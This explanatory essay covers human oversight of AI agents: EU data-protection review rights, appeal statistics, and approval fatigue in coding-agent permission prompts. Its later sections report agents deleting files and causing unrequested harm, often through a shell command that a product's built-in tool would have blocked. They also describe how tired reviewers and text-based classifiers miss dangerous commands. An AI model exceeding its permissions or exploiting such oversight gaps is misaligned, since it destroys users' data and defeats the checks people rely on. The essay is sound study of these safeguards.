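It's unclear, for example, whether a reviewer may rely on a summary. An agent could reduce a 40-page file to half a page, which would save the letting company most of those 50 hours. Read literally, "all the relevant data" seems to require more. Managers have long made decisions from summaries written by colleagues, though, and nobody calls those decisions automated. But here the same agent writes both the summary and the recommendation. If it misreads a payslip, the error appears in both, and the reviewer has no way to notice. A cautious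 company would therefore show the reviewer the original documents for any fact that could decide the case.

A company that allows no exceptions to its policy is taking a legal risk. Suppose an employee may correct a wrong income figure but must reject everyone who earns less than three times the rent. This employee arguably has no real authority, because they can't accept an applicant with large savings. The counterargument is that a clerk who applied the same policy with a pocket calculator would clearly be making a human decision, and that Article 22 doesn't require companies to give their staff discretion. This has some force, but the WP251 example of a human decision involves "other factors", and in its guidance, the Dutch authority also expects reviewers to look beyond the algorithm's inputs.

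If an employee carefully reads only a sample, say 30 of the 300 files, those 30 decisions may involve a person, but the other 270 don't. The EDPS notes that sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in the remaining cases may go unnoticed. Sampling is still useful for finding faults in the agent.

Careful reviewers also rarely disagree with an accurate agent, so a regulator can't rely on how often they change its recommendations. It would have to look at individual cases, including the reviewer's reasons, the time they spent and the documents they opened.

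### Why a user's own click is not a review

Many confirmation gates ask users to approve actions that they want for themselves. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a €3,000 refund. The agent shows the booking number and the amount, and the customer confirms that it should submit the claim. The airline's software then refuses the claim without any employee looking at it. The customer only confirmed that they wanted the money and had no authority over the airline's answer, so their click can't make the refusal a human decision.

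The same applies to a rental applicant who clicks "submit". At most, a separate box on the form could record the applicant's explicit consent to an automated decision, if they have a genuine choice. The company would still owe them the safeguards, including a human review on request.

Whether a confirmation counts as meaningful involvement is less obvious when the user is also the person who decides. A private landlord who lets out a flat commercially might use an agent to compare applicants and draft refusals. The landlord is the controller and can choose any tenant within the law. If they read the applications and choose a tenant, the decision is theirs, however much the agent helped. But if the prompt reads only "Send these 14 refusals?" and the landlord clicks "yes" to finish the task, the click shows that they wanted the emails sent, not that anyone considered the applicants.

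A reviewer under Article 22 acts for the controller, doesn't have to take the applicant's side, and may reject people for legitimate business reasons. The applicant benefits from the review only because the reviewer must look at the applicant's circumstances and be willing to reach a different result. A prompt designed to protect the user checks only that the agent is doing what the user asked, and the agent may be doing what the user asked when it rejects someone unfairly.

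This also limits how far users can set their own approval rules. The AEPD suggests letting users choose some limits themselves, such as requiring approval for purchases above a set amount, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. A landlord who switches off the prompt for small purchases is risking their own money, but switching it off for refusing applicants puts much of the risk on the applicants, and the landlord can't waive Article 22 on their behalf.

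## The right to human review after an automated decision

Suppose the letting company removes its approval button and the AI agent sends rejections on its own. The company relies on applicants' explicit consent and manually assesses anyone who declines, on equal terms. It may now automate the decision, but Article 22(3) of the GDPR still gives each rejected applicant the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

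At a confirmation gate, an employee approves the rejection before it goes out. The review under Article 22(3) comes afterwards, and only if the applicant asks for it. A company whose confirmation gate is only a formality still owes the applicant this review, and can't refuse a request on the grounds that an employee clicked to approve the rejection.

### What the applicant can ask for

Article 22(3) doesn't specify what the review must involve. The WP251 guidelines set much the same standard for this reviewer as for a person who confirms a decision before it takes effect, but this reviewer should also consider any new information the applicant sends. Running the agent again on the same file wouldn't meet that standard, and neither would having a chatbot answer complaints.

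The main advantage of a later review is that the person affected can provide new information. Suppose the applicant whose payslip was two years old now earns €2,800, which is enough for the €900 flat. An employee checking the decision before it took effect might have missed the date on the payslip, but the applicant knows her own salary and can send a recent payslip.

The main disadvantage is delay. The GDPR gives a controller one month to respond to such a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so the company may have let the flat to somebody else before anyone reviews the decision.

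The review also happens only if the applicant asks for it. If the agent rejects 300 people in a month and 15 of them ask for a review, nobody looks at the other 285 files. At half an hour each, the 15 reviews take seven and a half hours, compared with 50 hours for reading every file before the agent acts. A company that wants to save money will therefore prefer the later review, even if it leaves many more mistakes uncorrected.

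### What the company has to tell people

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a company that collects data from someone must tell them about any solely automated decision-making that Article 22 covers. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from elsewhere, such as a credit agency.

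These notices come too early to explain a particular rejection. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information at any time, along with a copy of their data, so a rejected applicant can find out what happened in their own case. For years it was unclear how much detail a company had to give. The leading case on this is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

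A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019.

The agency had told CK that it gave certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. When she tried to enforce the 2019 ruling, the City Council of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK took the matter to the Vienna administrative court.

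That court appointed an expert, who set out what CK would need: her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this.

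On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The judges derived this right from the purpose of Article 15, since people can't effectively state their view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must be concise and easy to understand, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The company must explain even a complicated system. For a credit profile, the judges suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

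CK's favourable score shows why the words "actually applied" matter. If the agency sent the phone company a different assessment from the one it sent her, it has to explain the difference. To check whether the underlying data are correct, an applicant can rely on the separate right to a copy of them.

The judges rejected trade secrecy as a general reason for refusing an explanation. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. An Austrian law that generally denied access where disclosure would endanger a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

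This is a sensible compromise because a company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. The process isn't quick, though. CK's dispute about a €10 phone contract was still in court more than five years after she won the first ruling.

### Turning an agent's log into an explanation

The letting company's agent may make dozens of tool calls for one application. The log records which documents it opened, what the credit agency returned and what the model wrote at each step. Sending an applicant the whole 40-page log would fail the CJEU's test, because a list of steps isn't a concise explanation. A sentence such as "our AI made an overall assessment of your application" would also fail, because it doesn't identify the data or the reason.

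The company could instead use the log to write something like this:

> We refused your application because our software recorded a monthly income of €2,400, and we require €2,700 for this flat. The software took this figure from your November 2024 payslip. It also read your credit report and your reference, which did not affect the result. With an income of €2,700, you would have qualified. The software did not consider savings or a guarantor. You can send us new information and ask an employee to decide again.

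The applicant can see that the payslip is out of date, but the company must also make sure that each of these sentences is true. The claim that the credit report didn't affect the result is the hardest to support. If ordinary code compares the income with the rent, the company knows exactly why the applicant failed. But there is no formula that shows which document was decisive when a language model weighs the whole file. The company could prompt the model for an explanation afterwards, but the output would be plausible and still might not match what produced the rejection.

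Testing the explanation is more reliable. The company can run the case again with an income of €2,700 and everything else unchanged, using a copy of the agent that can't send email. The AEPD lists non-repeatable behaviour among the vulnerabilities of agents, so a single run isn't enough. If the agent rejects the original file in 19 of 20 runs but the changed file in only one of 20, the company can fairly say that income decided the case.

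If the agent rejects the original file in only 11 of 20 runs, the rejection was close to a coin toss. No honest explanation would satisfy the applicant, and the company should stop using the agent for this decision until it has fixed the problem. In a safer design, the agent extracts facts from the documents and ordinary code compares them with the company's criteria.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

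On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company in *Zwischenbilanz 2025*. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked for the reasons, the company didn't adequately meet its duties to inform them and give them access to their data.

The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve how it handled such requests. The company accepted the penalty. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, said that anyone who lets software decide about people must be able to explain the main reasons clearly.

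Berlin's authority had already fined a bank €300,000 in a similar credit card case, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. Both fines concerned poor explanations, so a company with a valid exception for its automated decisions can still face a large fine if its staff can't explain them.

The duty can also fall on two companies. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority found automated scoring by the credit agency KSV1870 unlawful, after an energy supplier used it to reject a consumer. The authority ordered both companies to disclose information. A letting company that relies on a bought-in score should therefore have a contract that requires the agency to help it answer applicants' questions.

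### The impact assessment before launch

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of personal aspects, when significant decisions about people are based on it. Article 35 doesn't contain the word "solely", so the letting company probably needs an assessment even if an employee reads every file.

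The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to deal with them. Where appropriate, the controller must ask those people or their representatives for their views. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

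For an agent that decides alone, the company should use the assessment to check that it can handle the reviews. If 5% of the 300 rejected applicants ask for one, an employee needs seven and a half hours a month to do them. If a faulty update makes the agent misread payslips and 20% ask, the reviews take 30 hours. A company that has assigned one employee to reviews for one day a month would then miss its deadlines when applicants most need the reviews.

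### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit assessment. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

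This right also covers decisions in which a person was genuinely involved. If a recruiter carefully considers a candidate but relies on a ranking from a high-risk system, Article 86 can apply even though Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. Article 86 therefore fills part of the gap that Metikoš criticised after the Amsterdam rulings, where genuine human involvement reduced a driver's right to an explanation.

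The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right, and it doesn't include a review by a person. Because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, people probably can't make much use of Article 86 before December 2027.

### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further for people who work through apps. It requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally harmful. A platform can't avoid this requirement by obtaining consent or promising a later review.

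Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of other decisions, whether an automated system took them or only supported them. The platform must name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the reasons. If it suspends someone or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for review.

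If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of taking it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. The GDPR's provisions on review don't explicitly include a duty to prevent similar decisions, though it would help the other applicants whose old payslips the letting company's agent had misread.

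The directive also protects the employees who oversee these systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. It requires a human to make the decision to suspend someone, but doesn't specify how much thought the decision-maker must give it, so the courts may have to decide whether a token approval is enough.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | On request | On request, normally with a reply within a month |
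| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from most listed high-risk systems, with similar effects | On request | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Taken or supported by automated systems, with significant effects on platform workers | On request, and always in writing for serious decisions | On request, with a reply within two weeks; a human must decide on suspensions and terminations |

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the required laws. It put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. A directive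 generally can't be enforced against a private company until a country has adopted it, so many of these workers still have to rely on the GDPR.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relies mainly on safeguards that apply after the decision. Controllers must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

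### What an agent system needs

A company can't add these rights to an agent just by putting an email address at the bottom of its rejections. The letting company would need at least the following:

- A notice with each rejection that software made the decision, with the main reason and a link for requesting a review. WP251 recommends such a link at the point where the person receives the decision.
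- A stored record of the documents the agent read, the results of its tool calls, the company's instructions and the version of the model. Without the exact inputs, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent misread a payslip or the applicant sent the wrong one. The company should keep the record for as long as applicants can realistically contest the decision, and then delete it.
- A reviewer who didn't configure the agent. Article 22 doesn't expressly require this, but an employee who wrote the income rule may find it hard to see why an applicant deserves an exception. The reviewer also needs the authority to make one.
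- A deadline for the review. One month is the normal legal limit for a reply, but a company that lets flats within a week needs to answer in a day or two if the review is to be of any use.
- A way to undo the rejection. The employee must be able to put the applicant back in the running, and the correction must reach any other system to which the agent has sent the result.

The last item is the hardest, because changing "rejected" to "accepted" doesn't help an applicant if somebody else has already signed the lease. The company could hold each flat for two days after sending the rejections, or offer a successful complainant the next comparable flat. If it can do neither, there is a strong case for having a person consider the application before the agent rejects it.

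### How many people appeal, and how often they win

The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many people ask for a review under Article 22(3). Better figures are available under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The DSA lets users complain to a platform about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, and then take the dispute to an independent body.

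Most content moderation decisions matter less than losing a flat, and many wouldn't fall under Article 22. But software makes a large share of them, and complaining is easy. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of the appealed decisions.

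*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the largest platforms' official reports, found a higher rate for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%. The differences between services were large:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
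| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Global Dating Insights reports that in the same half-year, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and later checks found 97.6% of those automated decisions correct. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If it removed a similar number in late 2025, it received about one complaint for every seven removals in that period.

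A 97.6% accuracy rate is hard to reconcile with a 46.2% reversal rate. At an error rate of 2.4%, 100 million automated decisions would include 2.4 million mistakes, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The two figures must cover different decisions or use different standards. For instance, complaints can also concern suspended accounts and posts that TikTok declined to remove.

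Even with consistent figures, a high reversal rate wouldn't mean a high error rate, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose the letting company's agent rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A hundred of the rejected applicants ask for a review, including 30 of those 50. If the reviewer judges every case correctly, the reversal rate is 30%, although the agent's error rate was 5%. The reversal rate also leaves out the other 20 wrongly rejected applicants, because they didn't ask for a review.

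A low rate like YouTube's 9.6% is just as ambiguous, because it could reflect accurate first decisions, many hopeless complaints or reviewers reluctant to reverse decisions. YouTube also accounts for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that the large platforms imposed for clearly unfounded complaints. These suspensions may stop abuse but may also discourage people with a good case from complaining.

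The DSA prohibits platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a parliamentary question from January 2026, asked the Commission how it enforces that ban. The published reversal rates don't show how closely anyone looked at each complaint.

In the second half of 2025, users took 14,989 disputes to an independent body, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

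That percentage partly reflects missing evidence. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from five dispute bodies. In 66% of decisions on restricted content at one of them, User Rights, the platform hadn't supplied the information reviewers needed. The user won nearly all of those cases by default. In cases with a full legal review, 72.1% of the platforms' assessments failed. Employees of User Rights and of a company that sells moderation services wrote the article, so they have an interest in the system's success.

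Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a similar result for another body. The centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions where it could see the content, up from 59% in its previous report. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. YouTube, which Google owns, told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards and that YouTube wouldn't share user data without a GDPR-compliant agreement.

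Winning a dispute doesn't always change what happens to the content either, because these bodies' decisions aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that, in User Rights' cases, the content ended up as User Rights had recommended about 90% of the time on TikTok and about 13% of the time on Meta's platforms. Meta users got what they had asked for in fewer than 7% of cases.

The letting company can more easily make a review effective, because its own employee decides and can change the result directly. But the DSA figures suggest that a small number of complaints doesn't prove that an agent works well. If only three of 300 rejected applicants ask for a review, the agent may be accurate, or the other 297 may have found the link too late, missed it or already signed for another flat.

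## Why people stop reading approval prompts

A confirmation gate stops a wrong action only if the person answering the approval prompt reads it. People who see many prompts often stop reading them and approve out of habit, which researchers and AI companies call approval fatigue.

Most of the evidence concerns programmers whose coding agents ask permission to run commands on their own computers. These programmers have a strong reason to read the prompts, because a bad command could destroy their own work. The letting company's employee has less to lose from a wrong rejection, so the company can't assume that its staff will read more carefully than programmers.

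### How approving becomes a habit

People new to an agent read its approval prompts because they don't know what it will ask for. By the fortieth request to run the same tests, they recognise the prompt and click before reading the command. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

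Dangerous commands are rare, which strengthens the habit. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous command and a programmer answers 100 prompts a day. The programmer will meet one about every two working weeks. Reading every prompt for 20 seconds would take about five and a half hours for each dangerous command found. Approving without reading does no harm the other 999 times, and it lets the agent get back to work at once.

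At the letting company, mistakes are probably more common. If 5% of 300 monthly rejections are wrong, the employee sees 15 wrong ones a month. A programmer who mistakenly approves the deletion of a folder will eventually notice that it's gone, but the employee rarely finds out which rejections were wrong, because most rejected applicants just look for another flat.

Reading a prompt properly also means stopping other work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that users have to supervise the agent while finishing their own task. To judge a command, a user has to recall what the agent was doing, why it needs this step and what could go wrong. Drawing on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, they argue that people don't easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task. The more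 the agent does alone, the less its user knows about the state of the work when a prompt appears.

Their position paper relies on earlier research, but users describe much the same experience. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically reported dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they open a chart with a specific goal, and the alert is about something else.

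Even a user who reads every word may learn little, because many prompts show a command but not its effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Similarly, `cargo build` compiles a program written in Rust, but if the project includes malicious code from somebody else, the command can also read the user's login keys.

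Harmless actions can look alarming for the same reason. In another of their examples, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the result. A user who struggles through several prompts like this learns that reading them doesn't help much. The letting company's prompt, with only a name and "Recommendation: reject", is similarly unhelpful to read.

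Attackers may exploit tired reviewers by slipping a harmful request in among many routine ones.

### Browser warnings and clinical alerts

Web browsers had this problem long before AI agents did. A browser shows an SSL warning when it can't verify that a website is what it claims to be. The cause may be an attack, but often the site is just misconfigured. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, cite earlier research that found 20% of the thousand most popular sites using SSL triggered a false warning. They suggest that so many false warnings can train people to click through all SSL warnings.

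Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings but only 33.0% of Firefox's. For warnings about malware and phishing sites, which were almost never false alarms, the rate was between 9% and 23%. How often people ignored a warning therefore depended heavily on which warning they saw.

Several differences between the browsers may explain the gap. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and took three clicks to dismiss, while Chrome's took one. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, so it showed fewer repeated warnings. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, so its figures left out the warnings that users were most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. They doubt that the number of clicks mattered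 much, because the extra click in Chrome's malware warnings didn't make users more cautious. They also found that 47% of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

Google later redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice more prominent. The share of users who heeded it in everyday browsing rose from 37% to 62%, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*. But the designers admit in *Improving SSL Warnings* that they failed to make people understand the warning. Three years later, Malkin and Egelman (2018) still called poor comprehension an unsolved problem in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*.

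Design can therefore greatly change what people click without improving their judgement. That is enough for browser warnings, because leaving a suspicious site is nearly always safe. But an agent would be useless if its approval prompts steered everyone towards "no", so the people reading them have to be able to tell good requests from bad ones.

Doctors and nurses also override many of the alerts that clinical software shows them about matters such as drug interactions and overdue vaccinations, often for good reasons. Earlier studies found that they override between 49% and 96% of them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to find out whether clinicians were overloaded with alerts or had become desensitised to them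 over time.

The results pointed to overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But responses to six new reminders didn't decline over the following months, and clinicians with more patients were no less responsive. An earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial found that response rates fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, the number of alerts and their needless repetition may matter more than how long someone has been seeing them.

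### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

That admission greatly weakens the argument. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. Someone who approves 97% rejects six prompts in 200, which could be the dangerous one and five harmless ones. Someone who never thinks about safety might have the same approval rate, perhaps because they rejected six prompts after changing their mind about the task. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that users became more tired, since the agent may have become better at proposing acceptable commands.

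Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is evidence that the same people don't approve everything. But the gap doesn't measure carelessness, because plans and permission prompts ask for different kinds of decisions. A plan involves many choices that a programmer might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision. There is little to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests.

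To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to show them a prompt that they ought to reject.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt didn't run the command.

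The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's approval classifier, the language model that checks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

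| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. If equally inattentive people had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate didn't change with session length.

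### Would people do better on their own projects?

Anthropic assessed its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It chose which commands to test but didn't list them there, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic's interest in the results is a reason to want an independent repetition, though it isn't evidence of an error in the study.

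The artificial setting is a more specific problem, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and were being paid to complete a task. Akhawe and Felt describe two laboratory studies of browser warnings that show how much such conditions can affect whether people click through. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In the other, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

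Programmers would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own computers. But even at three times that rate, they would miss most of them, and they would need more than six times that rate to match the classifier. The exact rate is doubtful, but there is much less doubt that people often approve commands they should reject.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command, so those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

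Even the early testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of those misses. Some testers may have formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. Giving reviewers more breaks would address only part of the problem.

People can do much better than this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day's worth of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

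Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the amount of money or the data involved. Participants could see that the assistant was asking to buy a $25 lounge pass or read their bank transactions, and about two-thirds refused each request. Most let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but that could do little harm.

Conditions were also unusually favourable, so clear wording may account for only part of the difference from Anthropic's result. Participants spent less than two and a half minutes answering prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they soon had reasons to say no. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions automatically, which left ten prompts per person. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts brought no improvement in such a short session.

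The classifier's 89% also depends on the commands in the test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a rival approval system, CAPER, which looks at a command's effects. On the YoloFS-Ext benchmark, 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm when Claude Code used auto mode, compared with 6.9% when it used CAPER. On another benchmark, SABER, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. Like Anthropic, the researchers were testing their own system, but their explanation is plausible: a classifier that judges commands by their text can miss a hidden effect, just as a person can. Anthropic's comparison shows that its classifier is much better at catching commands that look dangerous, but not that it catches 89% of all harmful actions.

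### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

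Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These sessions were neither a random sample nor matched for the kind of work. Programmers who handle live systems may prefer manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, and their mistakes would be more serious whichever mode they used.

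The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose six of every 10,000 sessions in each mode cause serious unintended harm. If the system flags 95 of 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions behind its percentages, so readers can't rule this out. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

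### When users switch the prompts off

Some people who are tired of prompts stop them from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much, because Python can run almost anything. It doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Apart from these rules, 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

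These figures are better evidence than the approval rate because they record choices that weaken or remove the approval step, though not the reasons for those choices. Somebody may bypass the prompts because they are working in a sandbox, where a mistake can do little damage, or because they want the agent to work overnight. Still, a company that counts only the prompts its users answer will miss many commands that nobody was asked to approve.

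Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when agents misuse files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the software site GitHub, covering Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and ten other products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

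User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. At least six involved both problems.

The reports also show that closer attention from users wouldn't be enough. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 cases, and failures in the surrounding software contributed to 218 (a report could have several causes). For example, some products blocked an agent from deleting a file with the built-in tool but let it delete the same file with a shell command.

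The 290 reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a harmless mistake. They also don't include a comparison with users who kept the prompts on. Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 automatic approvals to users who faced hundreds of prompts per session, which is likely for many of them but hard to establish from a public complaint. The reports do show that the harm can be serious, since it was permanent in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered.

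### What programmers report about their own care

Independent surveys also find that many people approve requests without reading them carefully. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Most adjust their attention to the risk, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the prompt makes a dangerous request look different from a routine one.

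In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or connecting to the internet. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

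Even among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Code stays in the project, where a colleague may later find fault with it, while a command may leave no trace in the code.

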